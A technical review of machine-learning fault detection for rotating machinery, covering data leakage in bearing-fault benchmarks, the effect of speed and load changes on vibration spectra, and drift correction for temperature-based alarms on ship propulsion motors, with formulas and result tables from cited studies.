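Vieira and colleagues then turned to real recordings. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes two of the test rigs. At Case Western, experimenters used electric sparks to cut single pits, 0.2 to 1 mm wide, into bearings for a two-horsepower motor and recorded vibration at loads from zero to three horsepower. The Paderborn University collection has 6 healthy bearings and 26 damaged ones. Of the damaged bearings, 12 have artificial damage and 14 have damage from accelerated life tests, which is closer to real wear. Vieira and colleagues used only damage from the life tests. Their third data set, from the University of Ottawa, has recordings of 20 bearings at a single load and speed, each when healthy, with a weak fault and with a severe one.

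For Paderborn, they trained a convolutional network on some of the bearings, using three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repeated measurements and the first three quarters of each recording. They split the held-back data into several test sets and tested the same trained network on each. They repeated the procedure for 20 random choices of bearings. The network has one output for each type of fault, and the score is the average AUROC of these outputs, so it measures how well the network identifies the type of fault, including telling one type from another. The table gives the results for raw vibration signals.

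| Test recordings | Paderborn | Ottawa | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Training bearings in a new condition | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Training bearings, repeated measurement | 0.99 | no such test | no such test |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Paderborn data, the same trained network scored 0.99 on a repeated measurement of a bearing from the training set and 0.54, close to guessing, on a new bearing. Converting the signals into frequency spectra raised the score on new bearings only to 0.61, while the score on repeated measurements rose to 1.00.

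The drops in accuracy in earlier comparisons could have had another cause. Rosa and colleagues cite a study of the Case Western data by Hendriks and others in which accuracy fell from 95% to 53% when the researchers divided the data by fault size instead of load. In a study by Abburi and others, a simpler model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5%. But dividing the data differently also changes the training data. A unit-wise split removes some bearings from training, so the model may do worse simply because it has seen less variety. Reduced variety can't explain the Paderborn result, because the training data stayed the same and only the test recordings differed.

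The objection is still partly right, because a company that tests on some of its bearings and then trains the final model on all of them may get a better detector than the unit-wise score indicated. The p-values that Vieira and colleagues report, down to one in a billion, also overstate the precision, because all 20 random choices draw on the same few bearings. The conclusion hardly depends on those p-values, though, because the gap is 0.45.

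The Case Western gap is harder to interpret. Vieira and colleagues left the healthy recordings out of this experiment, so it tests only whether the network can distinguish types of damage. Each network was trained on three recordings, one for each type, and scored 1.00 on the same three bearings at other loads but 0.63 on other bearings. Every faulty bearing in this collection has its own combination of damage type, location and size. The other bearings in the test all had pits of a different size from those in training, so pit size may explain part of the drop.

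The internal features of one of these networks support the explanation that it memorised the bearings. Vieira and colleagues identified the features that most influenced its decisions. These features had almost the same values in all recordings of one bearing, whatever the load, but many had quite different values for other bearings with the same type of damage. On bearings not used in training, the network scored 0.95 for inner-ring damage but only 0.54 for outer-ring damage.

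At Ottawa the gap in score between new and known bearings was only 0.03. One reason is that in the test for known bearings, only the recordings of severe faults came from bearings used in training. Another is that every bearing in the data set appears both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it is damaged in a given recording, though it does narrow down the type of damage. The constant load and speed, which make the task easier than at Paderborn, may also partly explain the score of 0.87 on new bearings.

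### How common the flaw is

Earlier reviews cited by Vieira and colleagues found that 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data had split the data in a way open to this kind of bias. Another review of 55 papers on bearing faults from 2020 to 2024 found that only six had split their data rigorously. Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. Five of the 18 reported a score of 100%, and all but one of the others reported at least 97%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were randomly selected, all from one leading journal, so it can't give an exact rate for the field. It shows that the practice continues in respected journals.

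Dividing the data by operating condition probably persists because it looks strict. It tests the detector at a load absent from training, which is a real requirement, but it can leave the same damaged bearings in both the training and test sets. A detector that recognises damage only in those bearings is useless to a maintenance crew, which will replace them and need the detector to judge new ones.

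Even researchers who want to keep training and test bearings separate have trouble with the Case Western data, because it has only two healthy bearings. Hendriks and others divided the healthy recordings by load, which put both bearings in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues trained with the healthy bearing from one end of the motor and tested with the one from the other end. This keeps the same bearing from appearing in both sets, but each set has only one healthy bearing.

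Some published results seem to contradict these findings. The original Paderborn study from 2016 reported an accuracy of 98.3%, apparently with a strict division by bearing, and two later studies that gave clear instructions for such a division also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, but the results could still be correct because the evaluations differed. Vieira and colleagues measured AUROC rather than accuracy, added two bearings to the original selection, and used vibration, whereas the original study centred on motor current. The choice of test bearings may also matter. In their evaluation, the deep network's standard deviation between divisions was 0.13 to 0.20, so a single favourable division can give a score far above the average. Until someone repeats the high results over many divisions, they are weak evidence that a network can learn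 general signs of damage from so few bearings.

### More bearings and better features

More bearings in training improved the results on every data set. On the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues trained with one, two, three or four of the five bearings available for each fault type. They adjusted the length of training so that the network always processed about the same total number of samples. The average score on new bearings still rose with the number of bearings, as one would expect if each additional bearing makes memorising harder. Paderborn has far more recordings than Ottawa, but the network did much worse there. Vieira and colleagues attribute this mainly to Paderborn's small number of distinct combinations of bearing and health state, 17 compared with 60 for Ottawa.

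The second remedy is to give the model features that depend on damage for physical reasons. When a ball rolls over a pit in the outer ring, the housing rings briefly, like a struck bell. The rate of these impacts follows from the speed and the dimensions of the bearing. For a bearing with n balls of diameter d, whose centres run on a circle of diameter D, it is

f = (n / 2) · (1 − d / D) · r

where r is the number of shaft turns per second and the balls press straight outwards. With nine balls, d/D = 0.2 and 30 turns a second, the rate is 108 impacts a second. Any bearing with these dimensions has the same rate at that speed, so it says little about which individual bearing is on the shaft. To find it, engineers trace the rise and fall of the ringing and compute the spectrum of this curve, known as the envelope spectrum.

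In the main evaluation, over 100 unit-wise divisions, Vieira and colleagues tuned each model before testing it. One model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the strength of the envelope spectrum at the calculated fault rates and five simple measures of the signal's size and shape. For each data set, the table shows results for the deep network with its best type of input.

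| Data set | Deep network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 0.75 (envelope spectrum) | 0.85 |
| Paderborn | 0.80 (envelope spectrum) | 0.70 |
| Ottawa | 0.93 (frequency spectrum) | 0.86 |

The random forest did better on Case Western and on a fourth data set, from Hanoi, where it scored 0.81 against 0.77. The deep network did better on Paderborn and Ottawa, but on Paderborn it needed the envelope spectrum, since it scored only 0.55 with raw signals. The results therefore favour physical features when there are few bearings, but they do not show that simple models are better in general. A leaky test would have hidden these differences, because all three types of input scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on every data set when tested on unused parts of the training recordings.

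Calculating these features requires the shaft speed and bearing dimensions, and a plant may not have either on record. The sensor must also sample fast enough. Vieira and colleagues analysed the band from 500 to 10,000 cycles a second in the Paderborn and Ottawa datasets, which is far beyond what the grinder's sensor node can record.

Even with the better scores, the networks make many errors. When the Ottawa network is set to catch 90% of inner-ring faults on new bearings, it wrongly reports such a fault in 6.5% of the other segments. For faults in the cage that holds the balls apart, the figure is 46%. On Paderborn, it is 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults.

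Dividing the data by bearing can also leak information between the training and test sets. If all the faulty recordings contain electrical interference that the healthy ones lack, the network can learn the interference, and recordings of a new faulty bearing on the same rig will contain it too. In a plant, a sensor picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, and the records often list only the sensor's position, not which bearing was there at the time. Vieira and colleagues suggest dividing such data by sensor, or preferably by groups of neighbouring sensors. If the detector is meant for machines it has never monitored, they recommend dividing by machine, which is a harder test because machines differ.

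## What happens when load or speed changes?

The envelope spectrum of a pitted bearing has a peak at the rate at which balls roll over the pit. This rate depends on shaft speed, so the peak moves when the speed changes. Load mainly affects the strength of the vibration, but on many motors it also changes the speed slightly.

### How the fault line moves

The earlier formula for the outer-ring fault rate follows from how the balls move. The n balls, each of diameter d, roll between a stationary outer ring and an inner ring that turns r times a second, and their centres follow a circle of diameter D. The track on the inner ring has a diameter of D − d, so its surface moves at π(D − d)r. A ball that rolls without slipping moves at this speed where it touches the inner ring and is momentarily at rest where it touches the outer ring, so its centre, halfway between, moves at half the speed. The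 centre travels πD per lap, so each ball completes ½ · (1 − d/D) · r laps a second. All n balls pass a pit in the outer ring once per lap, so the rate is (n / 2) · (1 − d / D) · r.

A pit in the inner ring turns with the shaft and overtakes the balls, so its rate depends on the difference between shaft speed and ball laps:

f_inner = (n / 2) · (1 + d / D) · r

The 6205, a common bearing size, has nine balls, each 7.94 mm in diameter, centred on a circle 39.04 mm in diameter. Balls therefore pass over a defect on the outer ring 3.58 times per shaft revolution, and over one on the inner ring 5.42 times.

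| Shaft speed | Outer-ring line | Inner-ring line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,797 rpm | 107 Hz | 162 Hz |
| 1,730 rpm | 103 Hz | 156 Hz |
| 1,200 rpm | 72 Hz | 108 Hz |

Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* lists the test motor's speed as 1,797 rpm without load and 1,730 rpm at three horsepower. An induction motor slows down slightly under load, so testing a detector at a new load on this motor also tests it at a new speed.

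Suppose a detector measures the energy between 106 and 109 Hz. Without load, the outer-ring line falls inside this band. At three horsepower, the line is about 3 Hz below the band, so the detector measures only background noise even though the pit is just as deep. A band from 100 to 110 Hz would include the line at both loads but let in about three times as much noise. At 1,200 rpm, even the wider band fails because it contains the inner-ring line instead of the outer-ring line.

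Networks can learn such filters by themselves. *Knock Detection in Combustion Engine Time Series* (2022) examined the first layer of networks that detect knock, a form of faulty combustion, and found that the weights had formed a wave with one dominant frequency. If all the training data come from one speed, training does not favor a rule that adjusts to the shaft's speed.

Even a small error in the assumed speed can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics of Local Faults in Rolling Element Bearings* (Konstantin-Hansen) describes a worn bearing in a lathe turning at 1,916 rpm. A pit in the outer ring would have produced a spectral line at 80.81 Hz. The measured line was at 79.78 Hz, two and a half times the shaft speed, which is a sign of looseness. A 1.3% error in the assumed speed would have been enough to confuse the two. The formulas for fault frequencies also assume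 that the balls roll without sliding, and sliding can move the real line away from the calculated one, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019).

### How speed and load change the strength

The force from an unbalanced mass m at distance a from the shaft's centre is m · a · ω², where ω is the shaft speed in radians per second. *Domain-Shift Aware Neural Networks for Unbalance Characterization in Rotating Systems* (Junqueira, Umezu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with masses of 2.1 to 10.8 grams attached at 40 mm and shaft speeds of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rpm. The formula gives a force of 1.2 newtons for the heaviest mass at 500 rpm and 3.7 newtons for the lightest at 2,000 rpm. Ranking these two faults by vibration strength alone, as a fixed alarm limit does, would make the lighter mass look like the worse fault.

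Healthy parts also vibrate more at higher speeds. GlobalSpec's *Solving Tribology Problems in Rotating Machines* gives the energy at one defect frequency of a new bearing as 44 at 1,000 rpm, 81 at 1,800 rpm and 297 at 2,250 rpm. An alarm limit set for this bearing at 1,800 rpm could easily cause a false alarm at 2,250 rpm.

Load determines how hard each ball strikes a pit. As Konstantin-Hansen explains, a pit in the stationary outer ring always receives the same force. A pit in the inner ring moves in and out of the loaded side of the bearing once per turn, so the impacts grow and fade at shaft speed. This amplitude modulation adds weaker lines one shaft frequency above and below the main one. On a ship's propeller shaft turning 2.95 times a second, Konstantin-Hansen found a line at 35.19 Hz with these weaker lines around it and diagnosed an inner-ring fault, which an inspection confirmed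 after the bearing was replaced. At constant speed, a change in load changes the height of these lines but not their position.

Load also heats the machine. The heat from a motor's winding resistance grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts that heat to a quarter. Vibration responds to a new load almost at once, but temperature can take an hour or more to settle. If a detector uses both measurements and was trained only on settled operation, every start will produce combinations that were not in its training data, such as full load on a cold motor.

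### Speed against load in experiments

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, compared the effects of speed and load changes on a gearbox test rig. They trained a network at two steady conditions to recognise a healthy gearbox and three faults from vibration, without using speed or load as inputs. During the test, the rig switched from one condition to the other and back, and a fault appeared after the first switch. The speed changed between 2,000 and 1,500 rpm in one experiment, and the load changed between 20 and 15 newton-metres in another, a difference of a quarter in each case. The network identified a broken tooth with 80% accuracy when the speed varied and made no errors when the load varied.

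Han and colleagues then kept the part of the network that extracts features and trained a new classifier on its output, which raised the score from 80% to 95%. They suspect that the original classifier had become tied to details of the two training speeds. The test was fairly mild, because both steady conditions were in the training data and only the transitions between them were new. The training windows also overlap so much that the 1,984 samples per state and condition amount to about ten seconds of running.

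Xia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis*, recorded vibration, current and sound from eight motors, one healthy and seven with different faults, while a controller regulated the speed. In four conditions, the motors ran at constant speed and full load. The researchers trained on three of these conditions and tested on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. They also trained at 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400 rpm and tested while the speed or the load rose and fell. During training, their full model mixes recordings of the same fault from different speeds and separates features common to all speeds from features specific to one. The plain network only joins the three signals.

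| Test condition | Relation to training | Plain network | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 rpm | below the trained speeds | 37% | 57% |
| 1,800 rpm | between them | 68% | 83% |
| 2,400 rpm | between them | 83% | 96% |
| 2,700 rpm | above them | 51% | 80% |
| speed cycling from 1,200 to 2,400 rpm | between and at trained speeds | 79–80% | 93% |
| load cycling from 0 to 100% at 1,800 rpm | trained speed, but only full load | 99% | 100% |

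The load result holds only for vibration. With vibration alone, accuracy was almost 100% under cycling load, even though the network had never been trained at partial load, and 75 to 77% under cycling speed. With current alone it was about 36% in both cases, and with sound alone 45 to 50%. Xia and colleagues ran a fast and a slow load cycle, and the two published accuracies agree to the second decimal in all 13 versions of the model. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is safer to count them as one result.

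How quickly the speed changed hardly mattered. Each sample lasts 0.2 seconds, and even the fastest cycle changes the speed by only 120 rpm in that time. For a 6205 bearing, this would smear the outer-ring fault line in the spectrum over 7 Hz, but a 0.2-second recording can't separate lines less than about 5 Hz apart. A detector that uses windows of several seconds would be affected much more.

The experiment had only one motor for each health state, so the same damaged parts appeared in training and testing, which inflates the accuracy. The comparison between speeds is still informative because every test reused the same parts.

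The type of error also depends on the new speed. At 2,700 rpm, the plain network labelled 62% of the healthy samples as faulty and missed no faults. At 1,200 rpm, it raised false alarms on 20% of healthy samples and missed 35% of faulty ones. The full model had no false alarms at 1,200 rpm but still missed about a third of the faulty samples, including 97% of those from the motor with broken rotor bars. Weaker vibration at low speed is a plausible reason for the missed faults, though it may not explain every type. For a maintenance crew, the slow machine is more dangerous because nothing alerts them to a missed fault.

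### Workloads on a computer

A computer's workload affects its measurements much as load and speed affect a motor's. In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, Dória and Campos (2026) built a detector that reads 371 measurements a second from a Linux system and tries to warn before it fails. They trained it under a workload that mainly uses the processor, then tested it under one that stresses the disk and another that stresses memory.

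| Workload | Failures detected | Type named correctly, among those detected |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (training, cross-validated) | 95% | 100% |
| Disk | 41 of 45, or 91% | 14 of 41, or 34% |
| Memory | 47 of 50, or 94% | 22 of 47, or 47% |

For each of five failure types, the detector computes a weighted average of how far selected measurements are from normal, in standard deviations. It raises an alarm if the highest of the five averages stays above a limit for five seconds. The failure type with the highest average is the first guess at the diagnosis.

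Suppose a kernel failure under the training workload pushes disk activity 8 standard deviations from normal and memory use 4. Under a disk-heavy workload, where the disk is always busy, the same failure might push disk activity only 4 standard deviations from normal but memory use 7. Both cases are far enough outside the normal range to trigger the alarm. But the largest deviation is now in memory use instead of disk activity, so the diagnosis changes. Dória and Campos saw similar confusion under the disk workload, where the classifier mostly reported kernel and processor failures as memory-related.

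Bearings can produce the same error. A network trained at 1,797 rpm may learn that a spectral line near 107 Hz means outer-ring damage. At 1,200 rpm, inner-ring damage produces a line at 108 Hz, so the network would correctly raise an alarm but identify the wrong ring.

Detection kept working in the Linux study partly because Dória and Campos used healthy runs from each new workload to reset what counted as normal and where the alarm limit lay, while keeping the weights and the choice of measurements the same. This mild form of updating a model in use requires a period when the system is known to be healthy. Xia and colleagues made no such adjustment, and their model missed a third of the faults at 1,200 rpm.

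The experimenters caused all the Linux failures by injecting faults into the kernel's code. Most of the machine faults in this section were artificial too, including the spark-cut pits in the Case Western bearings and the prepared defects in Xia and colleagues' motors. Natural failures may develop more slowly and affect several parts at once, so the 91 to 94% figure and the motor results may not hold for them.

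### Giving the model the speed and load

One remedy is to give the model speed and load as inputs so that it can learn what is normal at each setting. If a machine has only a few settings, engineers can also prepare a filter for each. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) does this by multiplying the spectrum by a mask that keeps only the bands where fault lines should appear at the current speed.

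Both approaches assume that the speed and load readings are correct and that the training data covered the relevant settings. A model of healthy behaviour may need a further assumption in a new setting. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) assumes that a machine that was healthy just before a change is still healthy just after it. This is usually reasonable, but a weakened part may break during a start or a sudden jump in load, and the detector could then classify the damage as normal for the new setting.

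### Measuring by shaft angle

The other remedy is order tracking. A sensor records the shaft's position, and software converts readings taken at equal time intervals into readings at equal steps of shaft angle, for example 256 per turn. The spectrum then shows frequency in events per turn, called orders, instead of events per second. A pit in the outer ring of a 6205 bearing produces a line at order 3.58 even if the speed changes during the recording.

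This requires a precise position signal on the same clock as the vibration. HUMS Conference's *Bell 206B-1 planet-bearing endurance-test data*, recorded on a helicopter gearbox, has two such signals, but each is aligned with only two of the four vibration sensors. The dataset's page specifies which signal to use with which sensors, because the wrong pairing would assign vibration to the wrong shaft angle.

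Order tracking corrects only the shift in the line caused by changes in shaft speed. The line's strength still varies with speed and load, and sliding of the balls still shifts its position. Order tracking also makes fixed frequencies move to different orders as the speed changes. A housing resonance at 2,600 Hz lies at order 78 when the shaft turns at 2,000 rpm and at order 156 at 1,000 rpm. To avoid this, engineers can filter around the resonance and extract the envelope first, then convert the envelope to shaft angle.

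Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, combined the two remedies on a car's starter-generator. They chose the length of each window so that it always contained four turns of the shaft: 5,760 readings at 2,000 rpm and 2,880 at 4,000 rpm. The shaft frequency then falls in the fourth position of every spectrum. For each position, they fitted a curve to the healthy recordings,

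c₀ + c₁s + c₂t + c₃s² + c₄st + c₅t²

where s is the speed, t the load and the c's are fitted constants. They then subtracted the part that depends on speed and load from every new recording, as though the bearing were healthy. If the bearing is damaged, the excess vibration should remain.

Wheat and colleagues tested the method on six bearings at three combinations of speed and load, all absent from training. Accuracy was 94%, against 58% with an ordinary spectrum and 34% with an ordinary envelope spectrum. The method classified every sample correctly in 17 of the 18 pairings of bearing and speed. In the other, a healthy bearing at 3,000 rpm, it classified every sample as faulty. They assume steady running, known speed and load, new conditions within the trained range, and no resonance nearby.

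### Between and beyond the trained conditions

The advice to stay within the trained range assumes that a model is safer to use between the conditions it was trained on (interpolation) than beyond them (extrapolation). Xia and colleagues' results on motors support this. So does *LLM-based Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024), which trained on three of the four Case Western loads and tested on the fourth.

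The largest comparison gave less clear results. For *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten public collections of bearing data, with speed and load among its inputs. They ran 26 tests, each withholding one condition from training, and accuracy was above 80% in 17 of them. They conclude that the model interpolates well between conditions but does poorly at the edges of their range. The table compares results on three of the collections, HUST, XJTU and JNU, with those of the other two studies.

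| Data | Between trained conditions | At or beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, full model | 83%, 96% | 57%, 80% |
| Case Western, three training loads | 86%, 90% | 66%, 72% |
| Zou and colleagues, JNU | 82% | 67%, 87% |
| Zou and colleagues, HUST | 57%, 63%, 77% | 88% |
| Zou and colleagues, XJTU | 54% | 76%, 97% |

Zou and colleagues describe 65 turns a second as the highest speed in HUST, but their list of conditions goes up to 80, so the test at 65, where accuracy was 63%, was also interpolation. The worst result, 57%, came at 40 turns a second, and the best came at 20, the lowest speed in the collection. The XJTU figures are harder to interpret because a new operating condition in that collection also means new bearings.

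The distance to the nearest trained condition also affects accuracy. In the Case Western experiment, a model trained at zero and three horsepower scored 71% and 66% at the two loads in between. A model trained at two and three horsepower scored 79% at one horsepower, which is outside its training range but only one step away.

Zou and colleagues also report how often the model correctly told healthy from faulty. At 65 turns a second on HUST, it did so 80% of the time, which is higher, as expected, than the 63% for naming the fault. But HUST has one healthy class and three faulty ones, so if the classes are equally large, a detector that always raises an alarm would score 75%, only five points lower.

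Resonance is one reason interpolation can fail. Suppose a machine's frame resonates at 35 Hz with a damping ratio of 5%. Compared with a steady force of the same strength, a vibrating force moves the frame 1.5 times as far at 20 Hz, 10 times as far at 35 Hz and about 0.95 times as far at 50 Hz. A model trained at 20 and 50 turns a second that interpolates linearly would predict a factor of 1.2 at the midpoint, so a healthy machine would vibrate about eight times as strongly as predicted. Engineers can look for such peaks by running a healthy machine through its whole speed range, but the steps have to be small enough. This peak is about 3.5 Hz wide, or 210 rpm, so recordings spaced 1,000 rpm apart could miss it.

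## What happens when components age or are serviced?

A motor's vibration and temperature usually return to their old values when its load does, but wear and maintenance change the machine itself, so the old readings may never come back. A model of healthy behaviour still compares each new reading with the machine as it was during training. If a healthy motor now runs seven degrees cooler, that seven-degree difference appears in every temperature residual.

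Some of these changes are gradual. A battery's internal resistance grows over years, bearings wear, and gas sensors lose sensitivity. Other changes happen suddenly, when a technician replaces a fan, repairs a pump or installs firmware that makes the controller hold a different temperature.

Letzgus (2020), in *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring*, measured how common such changes are in 33 wind turbines in their first five years of operation. The data comprised 600 signals, mostly temperatures and oil pressures, over about two and a half years. Letzgus marked the changes by hand, using maintenance records and comparing each turbine with at least five neighbours. A third of the signals had at least one change, as did more than half of the gearbox signals. In one gearbox, a bearing ran clearly hotter after a crew replaced the cooling fluid. The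 share could be quite different elsewhere, because the turbines stood at only three sites and one site had a systematic problem with its temperature sensors.

A change partway through the training data also makes a model less accurate. If a bearing ran at 60 °C for the first half of the recording and at 70 °C for the second, a model with no input that distinguishes the halves may predict 65 °C throughout, which is always 5 °C off.

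Whether a signal changes gradually or abruptly gives some indication of the cause. Letzgus attributes gradual changes in turbine signals almost exclusively to faults, while abrupt ones can come from faults or maintenance. The link between gradual changes and faults may hold for young turbines, but it doesn't hold for batteries and gas sensors, which drift slowly even when nothing is wrong. The direction of a temperature change also helps identify the cause, since a failing component rarely runs cooler than before.

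### Ship motors after a change in cooling

Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, studied 45 electric propulsion motors on 15 ships, using 162 motor-years of minute-averaged measurements. Conventional protection shuts such a motor down when a sensor in its stator windings (the stationary coils) reads above a fixed temperature. The motors are so large that a hotspot can ruin the windings before the heat reaches a sensor, so Tveten and Stakkeland sought an earlier warning.

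Each motor has its own model, trained to predict the readings of six winding sensors. The model consists of boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The rest of the method uses only the residuals, so it would work the same way with a neural network. The inputs include power, speed and torque, both as measured and smoothed over time because windings warm up slowly, as well as the temperature of the cooling air and the time since the motor was last switched on or off. The model therefore accounts for load, but it has no input for the condition of the cooling system.

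On several ships, the residuals shifted abruptly. In the published example, they moved from being centred on zero to around −7 °C and stayed there. Tveten and Stakkeland traced the shifts to a maintenance operation that had changed how the motors were cooled. This is concept drift, as in the earlier example of a motor with a stronger fan.

### False alarms and masked faults

How much harm a shift does depends on the alarm rule. The ship-motor detector keeps a running score z for each winding sensor and updates it every minute:

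z_t = max(z_(t−1) + μ · e_t − μ² / 2, 0)

Here e_t is the residual, and μ is the average residual since the score last left zero, with a minimum of 30 °C. When μ is 30 °C, the score rises only while the residual is above 15 °C. The detector raises an alarm when any sensor's score passes 14,473. A residual that stays at 20 °C adds 150 points a minute and triggers the alarm after about 97 minutes.

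If a healthy motor runs 7 °C hotter because its fans have become less effective, the model underestimates its temperature. An ordinary prediction error of 13 °C is then enough to bring the residual to 20 °C and trigger a false alarm.

If the motor runs 7 °C cooler, the shift masks overheating. Tveten and Stakkeland simulated faults that heat a winding by 0.62 °C a minute, with a delay of up to 17 minutes before the sensor registers the heat. With a correct baseline, the residual takes 24 minutes to reach 15 °C, and the score takes another 39 minutes to pass the limit. Adding the average sensor delay of 8.5 minutes gives 72 minutes, close to the published median of 73. If the residual starts 7 °C too low, the fault needs another 11 minutes to make up the difference. The measured median rose by nine minutes, to 82. A crew could easily overlook this, as with the small negative offset described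 earlier.

### Telling a lasting change from a fault

Software that corrects the baseline automatically has to distinguish harmless drift from the start of a fault. Tveten and Stakkeland use duration to tell them apart. The faults they consider develop within a few hours, and they count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day.

They detect drift with a CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For one sensor, the test adds up the residuals since a possible starting point s and divides by the square root of the number of minutes:

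C = |e_(s+1) + … + e_t| / √(t − s)

If the residuals average m over n minutes, C equals |m| · √n. When the baseline is correct, positive and negative residuals largely cancel, so C stays small. An offset of 7 °C that lasts a day gives a C of 266, and an offset of 2.6 °C that lasts a week gives nearly the same value. The test can therefore detect small shifts, but it takes longer to detect them than large ones.

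The software computes C for each sensor over the past day, the past two days, and so on up to seven days, then adds the largest values from all six sensors. A shift of 7 °C in every sensor produces a score of about 1,600 after a day. A simulated fault heats one winding from 75 °C to the failure temperature of 145 °C in less than two hours and adds only about 100 to the one-day score for that winding's sensor.

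As a further safeguard, the drift test ignores the most recent four hours of data. The one real overheating event that Tveten and Stakkeland analysed took about two hours from onset to failure, so a fault like that would be over before it could influence the test.

They set the drift limit by running the test on separate data without drifts or faults and accepting 200 false detections across all the motors, or roughly one per motor every three months. That rate would be far too high for an alarm, but a false drift detection only makes the software recalculate its correction.

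### Two ways to correct the baseline

Both corrections subtract an estimated offset b from the residuals and leave the model unchanged. Once the CUSUM test detects a drift, the on-demand version sets b to the average residual over 400 minutes, from four hours before the detection to 2 hours 40 minutes after it. The lag therefore protects the detection of drift but not this average. A fault that began 70 minutes before the end of this period would raise its sensor's average by almost 4 °C, which the detector would then subtract from the fault.

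The continuous version has no drift test. It updates the offset every minute with a residual from four hours earlier:

b_t = (1 − α) · b_(t−1) + α · e_(t−240)

The constant α is small enough that the correction takes eight hours to absorb half of a new offset. After a sudden shift of −7 °C, b stays at zero for the first four hours, then reaches −3.5 °C at 12 hours and about −6.1 °C at 28 hours.

Retraining the whole model would take much longer, because it needs data from many loads under the new conditions. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending alarms after such a change until the model has been retrained, which would leave a ship's motor without early warning. Tveten and Stakkeland think retraining at fixed intervals is the most common practice. However, a drift can persist until the next retraining, when the new training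 data may mix readings from before and after the change.

### What the corrections achieved

The test used about 41% of the data, including the last two months before each drift and everything after it. Overheating is rare in these motors, so Tveten and Stakkeland inserted 1,000 simulated faults into each of three versions of the data. One version keeps the real drifts, which are downward, another reverses their sign to make them upward, and the third removes them. They set all alarm limits to give five false alarms in the validation data, or about one every 11 years of operation. Times in the table are medians in minutes.

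| Drift | Method | False alarms | Missed faults | Time to detection | Time left before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no correction | 13 | 66 | 73 | 49 |
| None | on demand | 9 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| None | continuous | 4 | 57 | 73 | 49 |
| None | fixed limit, 130 °C | 0 | 0 | 106 | 15 |
| Upward | no correction | 189 | 58 | 65 | 49 |
| Upward | on demand | 10 | 95 | 72 | 42 |
| Upward | continuous | 4 | 95 | 72 | 42 |
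| Upward | fixed limit, 130 °C | 1 | 0 | 98 | 15 |
| Downward | no correction | 4 | 68 | 82 | 48 |
| Downward | on demand | 9 | 30 | 73 | 56 |
| Downward | continuous | 4 | 30 | 73 | 56 |
| Downward | fixed limit, 130 °C | 0 | 0 | 115 | 15 |

Without correction, upward drift raised the number of false alarms from 13 to 189. The effect on a real crew could be worse, because the simulated detector pauses for 24 hours after every alarm. Under downward drift, the uncorrected detector raised four false alarms, fewer than with no drift, but it reacted nine minutes later and missed more than twice as many faults as the corrected versions.

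Correction has a price under upward drift, where the number of missed faults rose from 58 to 95. The simulated winding fails at 145 °C whatever the reason for its temperature, so a motor that already runs hotter has less time left when a fault begins. At 0.62 °C a minute, a typical detection after 72 minutes requires the winding to heat up by about 45 °C. If it starts above 100 °C, it will usually fail first. The uncorrected detector counts the extra heat from the poorer cooling as part of the fault and so reacts sooner. The offset may be harmless as a sign of damage, but the motor really is closer to its limit. (The published detection rates imply a total of only about 905 faults in this scenario, so the counts are best compared within a scenario.)

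The fixed limit catches every fault because the simulation guarantees it. A winding takes 24 minutes to heat from 130 °C to 145 °C, and the sensor delay is never more than 17 minutes, so the reading always passes 130 °C before the motor fails. Subtracting the average delay from the 24 minutes leaves about 15 minutes, as in the table. Tveten and Stakkeland point out that nobody could have set the limit as low as 130 °C without detailed records of how the motors run. They suggest using such records to lower the fixed limit and running the learned detector alongside it for earlier warnings.

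### Faults that develop too slowly

In every simulated fault, the temperature rises at the same rate, which comes from a single real event. The corrections rely on faults developing faster than drifts, but a blocked air filter or a failing pump may develop just as slowly.

The continuous correction follows a steady rise with a delay of about 15.5 hours, which is the four-hour lag plus an average smoothing delay of 11.5 hours. If a winding warms by 0.9 °C an hour, the corrected residual settles at 14 °C, just below the 15 °C at which the alarm score begins to rise. At that rate, the winding could go from 80 °C to 145 °C in three days without an alarm from the corrected detector, although a fixed limit would still catch the rise.

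A botched repair can cause the same problem suddenly. If a technician leaves a duct partly blocked, the temperature jumps and stays high, and after a day the software treats the new level as normal. Tveten and Stakkeland mention that a cap on the correction would be easy to add. Since failing parts rarely run cooler, it may also make sense to accept downward corrections automatically and have someone inspect the motor after a large upward one.

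### Ageing batteries

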